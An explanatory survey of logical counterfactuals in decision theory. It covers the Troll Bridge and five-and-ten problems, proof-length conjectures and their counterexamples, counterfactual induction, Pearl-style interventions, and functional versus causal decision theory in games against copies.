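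The result for logical inductors is less well established than the others. Demski hadn't checked the 2017 sketch in detail, and he left the proof out of the 2019 post. Paul Christiano doubted the argument and warned that the phrase "sufficiently large" and the use of Löb's theorem needed great care. He suggested working out what happens when a trader with 90% of the initial money wants the agent to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to certainty as soon as something is proved, this trader loses its influence at once. If prices move towards certainty quickly but not immediately, he expected the same result but could see how the difference might block the proof.

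### The rule that protects and misleads

All these proofs rely on some form of the chicken rule. Lines 5 and 6 of the first proof use the rule to show that if PA proves that the agent won't cross, the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. In the probabilistic proof, the rule is the only remaining explanation for crossing.

Demski calls this a catch-22, because an agent without the chicken rule can reject a good $10 bill over a spurious proof, but an agent with the rule can reject a good bridge. He thinks dropping the rule is too drastic, because spurious proofs are a much more common danger than trolls. Benson-Tilsen's theorem shows that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best action in the cases it covers. It doesn't cover the bridge, because it assumes that PA can prove each action's true payoff, and PA can't prove that crossing yields 10.

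Before Eisenstat published his example, Fallenstein had found a closely related one, the modified two-bill universe, in which the $10 bill becomes worthless if PA proves that the agent won't take it. Fallenstein's universe is defined in terms of what PA proves about the agent, whereas Eisenstat's refers only to the consistency of PA. The two conditions are equivalent for an agent that searches from the best outcome down. Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take the $10. Then PA also proves, vacuously, that taking the $10 yields 10, so the agent's first query succeeds and it takes the $10. PA can prove this too, so PA is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent PA proves everything, including that the agent won't take the $10. Eisenstat's example therefore shows that a universe can mislead the agent in this way even if its definition doesn't mention the agent's reasoning.

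The agent would avoid the failure if it could ignore the troublesome proof. One commenter proposed letting it abandon a line of thought that seemed harmful, or return to its earlier beliefs and think about something else. Demski doubted that it could do this at the right moment, because the proof is short and the agent would have to stop thinking very early, when its other beliefs are still poor. If it returned to its earlier beliefs, it would need a record of what to avoid, and that record could reveal what it was trying to forget. He instead proposes letting the agent assign a high value to crossing even when it supposes that PA has proved crossing is bad, which blocks the step from □P to P.

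### Does the result depend on the agent's default?

Armstrong suspected that the result depended on an arbitrary detail, which is what the agent does when every search for a proof fails. In the proof, the agent's crossing implies that it found a proof in favour of crossing. This implication would not hold if the agent crossed by default when every search failed.

Demski had two answers. First, it would be worrying if an agent reasoned sensibly only with the right default action, since a designer can't know in advance which default is safe. Second, the troll can adapt by also blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer reasons as if it controlled the consistency of PA, but it still expects an explosion because of circular reasoning.

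Armstrong then proposed an agent that searches through every possible payoff, including negative ones, before using its default. Demski showed, and Armstrong agreed, that the original proof still works for this agent with the original troll. PA easily proves that staying yields 0, so the search always stops by the time it reaches 0 and the default never matters. The default also doesn't matter for the agent with four questions, which would refuse to cross even if its default were to cross.

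### Is the refusal sane?

In Gurkenglas's informal version of the argument, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up and the agent had better not cross. On this view, the agent has correctly worked out what kind of agent would cross.

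Demski accepted the paraphrase and admitted that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but he didn't find it obviously sane either. He compared it to the reasoning of a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by exposing the queen. The player thinks that only bad players expose their queens, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move will therefore fail. Demski argued that the player has to work out where the move leads before judging it bad, without assuming that a bad player will make the remaining moves.

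Gurkenglas replied that such caution can be justified. A player whose skill varies from day to day, and who has just made several bad moves, should be wary of moves that look brilliant to weak players. Demski conceded that a player who has an independent reason to think a move foolish can take it as a sign that more foolish moves will follow. But the reasoning is circular if the move seems foolish only because bad moves would follow it, and those bad moves seem likely only because the move is foolish.

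The proof-based agent may have a reason to think it would cross foolishly that doesn't depend on the proof that crossing is bad. It never acts without a proof, and PA can't prove that the bridge is safe, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong. Eisenstat's argument from Gödel's theorem supports this reading, because it doesn't start by assuming a proof that crossing is bad. Demski said he could imagine coming to see this agent as sane. The probabilistic agent lacks such a reason, because it can take a calculated risk. It thinks it would cross foolishly only because of the proof that crossing is bad, and that proof works only because the agent accepts it.

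Other readers disagreed about whether the agent reasons as if it controlled arithmetic. Gurkenglas asked whether someone who jumps off a roof only after falsely proving that jumping is wise chooses to be insane by jumping. The insanity explains the jump rather than resulting from it. Demski replied that the agent chooses its action based on what the action implies, so it behaves as if it controlled everything that follows logically from crossing, whatever it may think about causes.

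Another commenter distinguished an observer's reasoning from the agent's, which explains much of the disagreement. An observer who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is broken and expect an explosion. The agent, while deciding, should consider only the effects of crossing. Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for decision theories that separate these two kinds of reasoning. According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski's argument about betting later persuaded Eisenstat that the observer's and the agent's expectations should agree much more closely than he had thought.

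### Trolls are rare

Demski uses the Troll Bridge problem to test theories of counterfactuals, because it is hard to work out what a theory recommends in complicated situations and much easier in a small artificial one. He doesn't claim that agents will often meet such a problem. The realistic cases he can think of involve alien superintelligences playing tricks on human-built AI systems, and these aren't high on his list of concerns. He also allows that the problem may be too hard, in which case we may have to accept agents that fail it.

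A test is useful only if it is fair, and unfair tests are easy to build. Fallenstein describes a universe that rewards an agent if its action differs from that of one particular program and punishes it if the actions match. That program always gets punished, although a very simple program can get the reward. The punishment doesn't show that the program chose badly, because it would still have matched itself if it had acted differently. The agent at the bridge seems to be in a different position, since it could apparently cross and get 10.

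Demski uses a similar contrast to explain why ordinary trial-and-error learners don't have this problem. A troll that punishes exploration can keep an initially pessimistic learner off the bridge, but an initially optimistic one crosses every time. A stricter troll could punish any crossing that isn't based on a record of successful crossings. No learner could then build up such a record, so every learner would fail. But these learners would be right to stay away, just as people are right to keep their hands out of a fire that burns them every time.

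## Can proof length separate real consequences from spurious ones?

Eisenstat devised his example to refute an idea that Scott Garrabrant had proposed at a MIRI workshop in May 2015. Garrabrant conjectured that, for any two statements φ and ψ, **ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ if the shortest proof of "if φ then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ then not-ψ".** Most people at the workshop thought this couldn't be right, but they failed to find a good counterexample and began calling the conjecture the "trolljecture".

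One of Garrabrant's examples comes from computer science. P is the class of problems that a program can solve reasonably fast, and NP is the class whose solutions a program can check reasonably fast. No one yet knows whether the two classes are the same. 3SAT is the NP problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables in a certain kind of logical formula makes the formula true. A textbook theorem shows that a fast method for 3SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP, so "if 3SAT is in P, then P = NP" has a fairly short proof.

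Suppose somebody proves that P ≠ NP. Then 3SAT is provably not in P, so "if 3SAT is in P, then P ≠ NP" is vacuously provable. But if 3SAT had been in P, P ≠ NP clearly would not have followed. Garrabrant's test gives the right answer as long as P ≠ NP is hard to prove, because any proof of the vacuous conditional must be nearly as long as the shortest proof that P ≠ NP.

### Why short proofs looked trustworthy

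A vacuous proof of "if φ then ψ" has to refute φ first. If the shortest refutation of φ is r lines long, explosion turns it into a proof of either "if φ then ψ" or "if φ then not-ψ" in a few more lines, so neither conditional needs a proof much longer than r lines. If one of them has a much shorter proof than the other, that proof is also much shorter than r lines, so it can't contain a refutation of φ and must reach its conclusion in some other way.

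Suppose, in the example of the two bills, that it takes 10 lines to prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the text of U(), and 10,000 lines to prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. Any proof of "if A() = 10 then U() ≠ 10" must then take nearly 10,000 lines, because combining it with the 10-line proof would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The true statement has the much shorter proof, so the conjecture gives the correct payoff, 10.

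Slepnev's trick of adding a long computation to U() can mislead an agent that acts on the shortest proof, but it doesn't refute the conjecture. If the computation lengthens the genuine proof to a million lines, the shortest proofs of both conditionals are vacuous ones of about 10,000 lines. Neither is much shorter than the other, so the conjecture doesn't apply.

Garrabrant's condition also doesn't cover suppositions that are easy to refute, even where people have firm intuitions about what would follow. One reader suggested that if 52 × 63 were 3126 (it is 3276), then 51 × 63 would presumably be 3063, but there would be no reason to expect a map that needs five colours. A quick calculation refutes the supposition, so every conditional that starts from it has a short proof. The example shows that proof length can't be a complete definition of real consequences, but it isn't a counterexample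 to Garrabrant's condition, which was offered only as a sufficient one.

Garrabrant deliberately kept the conjecture informal. "Much shorter" could mean half as long until somebody needed a better definition. "Legitimate counterfactual consequence" refers to human intuitions, since a formal definition would solve many open problems in decision theory. He also didn't choose a proof system. He worried about cases where PA can't prove "if φ then not-ψ" but a stronger theory proves it quickly, and that quick proof is why people reject ψ as a consequence of φ.

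### The refutation

In Eisenstat's example, the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that this yields 10, but PA instead proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0".

PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", but it doesn't prove "if the agent takes action 1, it doesn't get 0". This is because PA can't prove its own consistency, and if PA were inconsistent, the agent would find the proof it looks for, take action 1 and get 0. The conjecture therefore makes 0 the legitimate consequence of taking action 1. It makes the inconsistency of PA a legitimate consequence too. But PA is consistent, so it seems that the agent would have got 10 by taking action 1.

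People's intuitions about such a strange case may be weak. Eisenstat allows that the best description of the counterfactual might assign some probability to each payoff, but he still finds it surprising that any account of counterfactuals would assign certainty to the less intuitive one.

Workshop participants had discussed whether counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. But as in the bridge example, PA's inability to prove its own consistency would justify only uncertainty about the payoff, not a definite wrong answer.

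A defender could also object that it makes no sense to compare the length of a proof with the length of a proof that doesn't exist. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* deals with this by limiting the agent's search to proofs of length n. Both conditionals are then provable:

- The wrong one, "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", has a proof of length O(log n). This means that the length grows no faster than a fixed multiple of the logarithm of n, or roughly the number of digits in n.
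- The right one, "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10", has no proof of length n or less. If it had one, the agent would find it and take action 1. PA can prove the right conditional only by running the agent, seeing that it takes action 2, and concluding that the conditional is vacuously true.

If n goes from a thousand to a million, its logarithm only doubles, but the shortest proof of the right conditional becomes a thousand times longer. As n grows, the wrong proof therefore becomes shorter than the right one by an arbitrarily large factor.

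The example defeats the general argument for trusting short proofs because the wrong proof isn't vacuous. The proof assumes "the agent takes action 1", without ever refuting it, and infers that the agent's search succeeded. Eisenstat called this inference causally backwards.

Garrabrant's worry about stronger theories applies here, since a theory that includes "PA is consistent" as an axiom quickly proves that action 1 yields 10. But moving to a single stronger theory doesn't save the conjecture. Eisenstat noted that the example still works for theories that extend PA, so one can rewrite the agent and the universe to use the stronger theory too. A defender of the conjecture has to judge each agent from a theory stronger than the agent's own.

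### Scoring statements from inconsistent premises

Patrick LaVictoire worked out a version of this defence with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop, and presented it in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. The original conjecture compares proofs of two conditionals, whereas the revived one adds the supposition to the axioms, along with any true facts we want to keep, and allows the resulting set of axioms, S, to be inconsistent.

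Let d_S(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if φ has no proof, and let ¬φ mean "not φ". The score of φ is

ν_S(φ) = d_S(¬φ) / (d_S(¬φ) + d_S(φ))

The score of φ is 1 if S proves φ but not ¬φ, and 0 if S proves ¬φ but not φ. An inconsistent S proves both, so the score depends on the relative lengths of the shortest proofs. For example, if the shortest proof of φ has 200 lines and the shortest disproof has 1,800, φ scores 1,800/2,000, or 0.9, and ¬φ scores 0.1. LaVictoire interprets the score as something like the probability that φ would hold if S were true.

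When a contradiction has a short proof, no score can be close to 0 or 1. If the shortest proof of a contradiction from S has length N, then by explosion every statement has a proof of length N + 1 or less. All scores therefore lie between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). With N = 8, no score can be above 0.9 or below 0.1. LaVictoire thinks this may be an advantage. A mathematician can say a fair amount about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the theorem takes so long to prove, but very little about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3.

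He also gives a case where the score fails. Before Bertrand Russell found his paradox, mathematicians reasoned quite coherently about sets from axioms that lead to a contradiction in a few lines. The score fails here because it depends on the shortest contradiction that exists, even if no one has noticed it.

To evaluate action 1 in Eisenstat's example, LaVictoire takes as premises PA, "PA is consistent" and "the agent takes action 1". These premises are inconsistent, because the agent takes action 2 if PA is consistent. In the text of the universe, action 1 yields 10 when PA is consistent, so a proof from these premises that the payoff is 10 takes only a few lines. A proof that the payoff is 0 apparently has to go through Gödel's second theorem, find the contradiction, and use explosion. A payoff of 10 therefore scores close to 1 and a payoff of 0 scores close to 0, which matches intuition.

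The revived conjecture generalises this to any agent and universe that provability logic can describe. It uses a series of theories that starts with PA, where each later theory adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent. LaVictoire proposed that if we go far enough along this series and add "the agent takes action a", the payoffs with high scores are the correct ones. He meant this to describe what an outside observer should say about the agent, and made no claims about an agent that chose its actions by such scores.

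Two different payoffs for the same action can't both score well. A proof that the payoff is 5 becomes a disproof of 10 as soon as one adds that 5 isn't 10, so the two scores can't add up to much more than 1. But scores don't behave like probabilities in general. Suppose that a contradiction takes 600 lines to prove, that φ takes 300, and that an unrelated statement θ takes 200. If the proofs have nothing in common, the scores are roughly as follows:

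- φ scores 600/900, or about 0.67.
- "φ and θ" takes 500 lines to prove and about 600 to disprove, so it scores about 0.55.
- "φ and not θ" takes about 600 lines to prove and at least 200 to disprove, so it scores at least 0.25.

The last two statements split φ into two cases, so their probabilities would have to add up to the probability of φ. Their scores add up to at least 0.8. LaVictoire didn't know whether this flaw could break the conjecture.

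### The distant digit

Eisenstat found another way it fails. Let X be a statement that has neither a short proof nor a short disproof, such as "this very distant digit of π is even". Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action b yields 5. The agent takes a if it finds a short proof in PA that a yields 10, and otherwise takes b. Such a proof would provide a short proof of X, so the agent doesn't find one and takes b.

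Suppose we add the premises "PA is sound" and "the agent takes a" to PA. The agent takes a only after finding a proof that a yields 10, and since PA is sound, a must yield 10. This argument takes only a few lines and doesn't use X. Proving that a yields 0 would require disproving X or finding the contradiction in the premises, and both should take a long time. A payoff of 10 therefore scores close to 1, even if the digit is odd and taking a would in fact have yielded 0.

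Eisenstat aimed this at a version of the conjecture that adds soundness, while LaVictoire's version adds only consistency. Consistency is enough for a digit of π, because PA can calculate the digit. If the agent took a, PA would prove that the digit is even. If the digit were odd, PA could also prove that it is odd, so PA would be inconsistent. LaVictoire added a note to his post saying that his version fails too.

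The failure is the same as before. The short proof starts from the agent's action, concludes that the agent's search succeeded, and from this derives a fact about π. LaVictoire's extra axioms give the observer true information that PA lacks, but they don't prevent inferences from an action back to its causes. Eisenstat later said there was nothing deep about the example, since it is easy to produce statements that are hard to evaluate.

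One reader wasn't convinced that the answer of 10 is wrong, because if the agent really had taken a, there would have been a proof and the digit would have been even. The reader noticed that similar reasoning had defeated the original conjecture, but still preferred the revived version to the alternatives. An agent sometimes has to infer mathematical facts from its own action, for example to work out what a different but related program will do. Replacing every occurrence of the agent's program in the universe with the action would miss a program that isn't a copy of the agent but relies on the same mathematical facts.

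### A market for impossible worlds

The forum post *Counterfactual Induction* also uses proof length, but within a market like the one that produces a logical inductor. The new market has a separate price for each statement φ in each imaginary world A, a finite set of statements assumed to be true. This avoids dividing one tiny price by another. The post argues that people reason this way too. When people are asked how a lumber shortage in Estonia would affect the price of pencils, they imagine the shortage and ask what happens next, rather than estimating two probabilities and dividing one by the other.

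To settle bets about an impossible world, the market needs a value for φ in that world. The post's first proposal is the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from A and φ together, divided by the length of the shortest such proof from A alone. Suppose the proof from A alone takes 1,000 lines. If adding φ cuts this to 50, then φ fits badly with A and its value is 0.05.

This doesn't work when φ is unrelated to A, because neither φ nor its negation then makes a contradiction easier to reach, so both get a value of 1. The post therefore uses a similar ratio only as an upper limit, and allows any values between 0 and 1 that satisfy five conditions. In this list, "elementary logic" means the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

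- **Proof length:** The value of φ is at most the length of the shortest contradiction from A and φ, divided by the length of the shortest contradiction from A and any statement that follows from A by elementary logic.
- **Equivalence:** If elementary logic shows that two statements are equivalent given A, they have the same value.
- **Excluded middle:** The values of φ and not-φ add up to 1.
- **Unitarity:** A itself has a value of 1.
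- **Subadditivity:** The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the value of φ plus the value of ψ.

The last condition reflects how proofs combine. Refuting φ and then ψ refutes "φ or ψ", so a disproof of "φ or ψ" need not be longer than the two separate disproofs together. It may be shorter if there is a quicker way to refute both at once. The value of "φ or ψ" can then be lower than the sum of the values of φ and ψ, even if φ and ψ can't both be true. In ordinary probability theory, the probability of "φ or ψ" would have to equal the sum when they can't both be true.

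The suit of a playing card illustrates the difference, since each card has exactly one of four suits. Suppose every statement naming one, two or three of the suits has a value of ½. The values of a statement and its negation then add up to 1, and the value of an "or" statement is never more than the sum of the values of its parts, so excluded middle and subadditivity hold. But the values of the four single suits add up to 2.

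A market whose prices were always probabilities would lose money here. There are four statements of the form "the card belongs to one of these three suits". Each suit appears in three of them, so their probabilities must add up to 3, whatever the probability of each suit. Their values add up to 2. A trader could sell one share in each statement for a total of $3 and pay out only $2. The market therefore has to use a looser kind of price that satisfies conditions like the ones above. (The example assumes that the relevant proof lengths permit a value of ½ throughout.)

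The post proves only that values satisfying the first four conditions exist whenever elementary logic alone yields no contradiction from A. Its author was fairly sure that the same holds for the full set, and asked readers for counterexamples. A follow-up, *Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof*, describes the trading algorithm and uses a fixed-point theorem to argue that the market can always find prices at which the traders together make at most a tiny profit. The argument assumes that the values exist and leaves one lemma for a later post. It also doesn't establish what the market would learn, which is the main attraction of a logical inductor.

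Even if all this works out, the distant digit example seems to be a problem here too. Let A contain its premises. Adding "the payoff is 0" produces a contradiction within a few lines, because the premises quickly prove that the payoff is 10. Deriving a contradiction from the premises alone takes much longer. The proof-length condition then forces the value of "the payoff is 0" close to zero, even if the digit is odd.

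### Mazes and random theories

Two other proposals try to keep the appeal of short proofs without relying on one particular way of writing them. Donald Hobson's series *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs* replaces true and false with similar and different. Each possible expression is a point in an infinite graph. Simple rewriting rules, such as the rule that "p and q" can become "q and p", connect the points. A proof is a path from the theorem to the symbol for "true".

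Hobson then defines when two theories are trivial variations of each other. The definition requires translations in both directions that preserve which points are connected. One of his theories describes the integers with one symbol that adds 1 and another that subtracts 1. A second theory has symbols that in effect add 2, subtract 3 and add 5. The two count as the same because adding 2 twice and subtracting 3 once adds 1. Hobson hopes to define counterfactuals by considering all the equivalent versions of a theory and giving simpler ones more weight. The three parts of the series prepare for such a definition but don't supply one.

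The other proposal adapts the Demski prior, Abram Demski's method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements by building theories at random, instead of measuring proofs. The procedure starts with a theory that contains only the supposition φ, which must be consistent. It then draws sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely, and adds each one that is true of the natural numbers and consistent with the theory so far. The probability of ψ given φ is the probability that ψ follows from the theory built by repeating this step forever.

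Suppose φ is "7 × 8 = 54". The true sentences "7 × 7 = 49", "7 × 8 = 7 × 7 + 7" and "49 + 7 = 56" together contradict φ, so the theory can't include them all. The procedure rejects whichever one would complete the contradiction, and which one that is depends on the order of the draws. Long sentences tend to be drawn late, which makes them more likely to be rejected.

These are real probabilities, and φ always gets a probability of 1. The procedure also settles every statement, because it eventually draws whichever is true, the statement or its negation, and either adds it or finds that the theory already refutes it. If a simple proof leads from φ to ψ, the procedure will probably add the simple truths used in the proof early, and ψ then follows. This fits the spirit of Garrabrant's conjecture. The proposal describes these expectations as plausible, not known, and warns that they may be badly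 mistaken.

The procedure may do better with the distant digit, because it can draw a short truth directly, however long its proof is. If it draws "the digit is odd" early enough, the theory can't later imply that the digit is even. But no program can carry out the procedure, since no program can recognise all the truths of arithmetic. A program can approximate a version that checks for consistency with PA instead, but some false sentences are consistent with PA.

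### Lengths depend on the proof system

Two proof systems can prove the same theorems but need very different numbers of lines to prove a given theorem. Adding one of a system's theorems to its axioms can also shorten many proofs without changing which statements are provable.

This affects LaVictoire's best result, his treatment of Eisenstat's example, in which a payoff of 10 scores well because disproving it requires a proof of Gödel's second theorem. If the payoff takes 50 lines to prove and 4,950 to disprove, its score is 0.99. Adding Gödel's theorem to the axioms might shorten the disproof to 150 lines, which would lower the score to 0.75 even though nothing about the agent or the universe had changed. As one reader of LaVictoire's post pointed out, mathematicians constantly reuse theorems in this way. An agent that did the same would keep changing its view of what its actions lead to.

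The reader was willing to accept that counterfactuals depend on the mind that considers them. One could therefore measure how long a particular reasoner's own search takes to reach a contradiction. That measure would explain why set theory seemed coherent before Russell, since people were slow to notice the problem. But an agent choosing between two bills would again depend on the order of its search, which can make it take the $5.

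The alternative is an order that doesn't depend on any reasoner. A proposal that Eisenstat discussed treats proof length as a kind of time. Facts with shorter proofs come earlier, and a fact can influence only later ones. Eisenstat doubted that such an order exists. He found it absurd that either of the facts 417 × 596 = 248,532 and 251 × 622 = 156,122 should come before the other.

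## If the action is changed, what else must change with it?

Eisenstat's counterexamples to the proof-length proposals use inferences that run from an action back to its causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a standard way to block such inferences in causal models, called an intervention. In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first helps determine the second. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, deletes the arrows leading into it, and recalculates only the variables that can be reached by following the arrows out of it.

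### Cutting the arrows

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) uses a version of the Smoking Lesion in which a gene replaces the lesion. The graph has arrows from Gene to Smoking and from Gene to Cancer, but none from Smoking to Cancer.

Suppose half the population has the gene. Of those with it, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of those without it, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Then 80% of smokers have the gene, so 42% of smokers get cancer, compared with 18% of non-smokers. An agent that conditions on its action therefore refuses to smoke.

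Pearl writes an intervention as do(Smoking = yes). The intervention deletes the arrow from Gene to Smoking. Smoking was evidence of the gene only because of that arrow, so the probability of having the gene now stays at 50%, and the probability of cancer is 30%. The probability of cancer is also 30% under do(Smoking = no), so the agent has no reason to give up something it enjoys.

The cosmic-ray problem has the same structure. An intervention leaves the probability of a ray at one in a million, so the expected value of taking the $100 is just under $100 instead of −$900, even for an agent that is sure it will take the $1. In the basic Troll Bridge problem, crossing by intervention is not evidence that PA is inconsistent, so the agent crosses if it is confident that PA is consistent.

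The five-and-ten problem also becomes easy. Setting the action to "take the $10" deletes the arrow that connects the action to the output of A(), and U() returns 10. Even if the agent has proved that A() outputs 5, explosion doesn't follow, because the agent only calculates values along the graph's arrows and doesn't draw every conclusion that logic permits.

According to *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025), interventions have become the dominant approach to formal causal reasoning in AI. But they give an answer only once someone has drawn a causal graph, and the answer depends on how it is drawn. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* uses the feud in *Romeo and Juliet* as an example. If belonging to the Montague gang makes people brawl with the Capulets, then setting "brawls" to "yes" doesn't change who is a Montague. If the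 brawl is an initiation ceremony, the arrow points the other way, and the same intervention makes the person who brawls a Montague.

It is also unclear which node represents the action. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate model of a computer contains transistors, not a single node for "the agent's action". A designer can merge the transistors into one node, but the merged model may leave out something important, such as the machine overheating because an action takes too much computation.

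### Playing against a copy

The causal cut goes wrong when the environment contains a copy of the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein consider a single game between two identical deterministic programs, each of which knows the other is identical. The table gives the agent's payoffs.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
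|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best results under a causal intervention. Neither player's action causes the other's, so intervening on the agent's action doesn't change the copy's. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the agent expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, so both programs defect and get 1 each, instead of the 2 each they would have got if both had cooperated.

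The calculation relies on cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, which can't happen. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, a blog post on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, lists conditions that a causal equation has to meet. One is that its variables are distinct enough for every combination of their values to be possible. Variables for the actions of two perfect copies don't meet this condition.

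Many decision theorists still think that defecting is rational, since the agent gains 1 by defecting whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein reply by imagining a causal decision theorist that can rewrite its own program before somebody copies it. It will make itself cooperate, because the rewriting causes the copy to cooperate too. If it can instead rewrite itself only just after the copying, it will decline, because it now treats the copy's choice as independent. Its preferences are the same at both times, but it reaches different conclusions because of how it constructs counterfactuals.

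### Changing the output of the algorithm

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that the agent intervene on the output of its decision algorithm instead of on its physical action. For the game between copies, the graph has a node for the output of A(), with an arrow to each player's action. Setting this node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, for a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" yields 1, so the agent cooperates.

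The two theories have nearly the same formula. V is the agent's utility, P is its beliefs, G is its graph, and E is the expected value:

- Causal decision theory picks the action a that maximises E(V | do(Action = a)).
- Functional decision theory picks the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)).

FDT(P, G) is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of the calculation the agent is performing. This self-reference is harmless because the agent can name the output without knowing what it is. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, changing the output changes both the action and the prediction. The agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one.

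Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the output and everything that would change with it "subjunctive dependence". Two calculators on opposite sides of the universe are linked in this way if they work out the same sum. Colours that merely happen to match are not linked, since buying a green calculator in Paris wouldn't change a pink one in Tokyo.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a graphical version of updateless decision theory that makes the same cut but sets the whole policy. Both versions solve the five-and-ten problem as easily as the causal cut does, because setting the output of A() to 10 makes U() return 10.

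### Who draws the logical graph?

Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that takes any logical sentence and updates the agent's beliefs to a scenario in which that sentence is true. They didn't know how to define one, so functional decision theory requires somebody to supply the graph. Pearl explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for logical structure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in their theory, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can solve it.

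Finding the copies is part of the difficulty. A copy might be written in another programming language, or somebody might have scrambled its code to make it unrecognisable. If the agent's model of the world describes molecules, the agent first has to work out which molecules are running an algorithm.

Even a perfect detector of copies wouldn't be enough. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the right graph, the opponent's action has arrows from A() and from a random variable X, which determines whether the opponent matches or reverses the agent's choice. With this graph, cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 on average, and defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent should therefore cooperate, as it should with any opponent that matches it more than 75% of the time. But a search for copies would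 miss this opponent, and the agent would defect.

This opponent refers to the agent explicitly, but other programs may rely on a rough model of the agent or resemble it without referring to it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) covers imperfect copies by including in each problem's description a "dependence function", which gives every dependant's policy as a function of the agent's. This is enough for comparing decision theories, but an agent in the world would have to discover the function itself.

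An agent that searches for proofs about its actions doesn't need a graph. As a commenter on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* observed, it automatically treats any provably equivalent program as a copy of itself. But it uses "if … then" in place of an intervention, which is how spurious counterfactuals arise.

### Testing provable implication against Pearl's rules

In 1998, David Galles and Pearl published axioms for counterfactuals in causal models. A participant in MIRI's May 2015 workshop on decision theory suggested using three of them as a check on logical counterfactuals, and later carried out the test on the simplest candidate. On this account, y is a counterfactual consequence of x if PA proves "if x then y", or □(x → y). The results were as follows:

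- **Effectiveness holds.** In a causal model, setting X to x makes X equal x. The logical version is □(x → x), which is always true.
- **Composition holds.** If setting X to x would make W equal w anyway, then also setting W to w changes nothing else. In the logical version, if □(x → w), then y follows from x and w together exactly when it follows from x alone.
- **Reversibility can fail.** Suppose that setting X and W gives Y the value y, and setting X and Y gives W the value w. Then setting X alone should give Y the value y. The logical version is that if □(x and w → y) and □(x and y → w), then □(x → y).

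Reversibility fails, for example, when two copies of another program each print "yes" or "no" and neither PA nor the supposition x settles which. Let w be "the first copy prints yes" and y be "the second copy prints yes". Given x, w and y imply each other, but x alone implies neither. If both premises of reversibility hold, the conclusion holds exactly when PA proves that x implies at least one of w and y.

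One reader thought this failure might be desirable. Reversibility matters mainly for causal loops, and a loop can have two stable states, such as both copies printing "yes" or both printing "no". The test's author agreed that breaking this axiom seemed less serious than breaking either of the others.

The test also misses the most important fault in the five-and-ten problem, which is that supposing the agent takes the $10 can imply both U() = 10 and U() = 0. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, all three axioms hold trivially for that supposition. In Pearl's models, each variable has exactly one value after an intervention, but the translation into logic drops this requirement.

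### Running a different program

A comment on Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020) describes two ways to evaluate "if the vase had not been broken, the floor would not have been wet". One way is to add "the vase is not broken" to everything one knows and look for a logic that tolerates the contradiction. The other is to delete the fact that the vase is broken, along with anything that implies it, before adding the new statement. Pearl's method takes the second approach. The commenter thinks the designer is free to choose what to delete, though different choices can give different answers.

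An agent could suppose it takes the $10 by deleting the fact that it runs A() and imagining that it runs another program. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* gives pseudocode for this, in which U() takes the agent's program as an input. To evaluate an action, the agent constructs a program that takes that action in the present situation and otherwise behaves as before, then looks for proofs of what U() returns for the new program.

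In the five-and-ten problem, the agent compares a program that outputs 5 with one that outputs 10. PA proves that U() returns 5 for the first and 10 for the second. Unless PA is unsound, it can't prove that U() returns any other value for either program, so the agent finds no proof that taking the $5 is better and takes the $10. The statements the agent tries to prove don't depend on its own output, so Löb's theorem causes no problem here.

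A commenter on the post called the construction "basically CDT" (causal decision theory) and doubted that it would work in problems with predictors or copies. U() can take the agent as an input only because the designer has already separated the agent from the rest of the universe.

The post concedes a related failure. Suppose the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that reads its code and cooperates only if doing so makes the agent cooperate. To evaluate cooperation, the agent imagines being a program that simply cooperates. Such a program would cooperate whatever the opponent did, so the opponent defects. The agent therefore expects defection whatever it does, and defects too.

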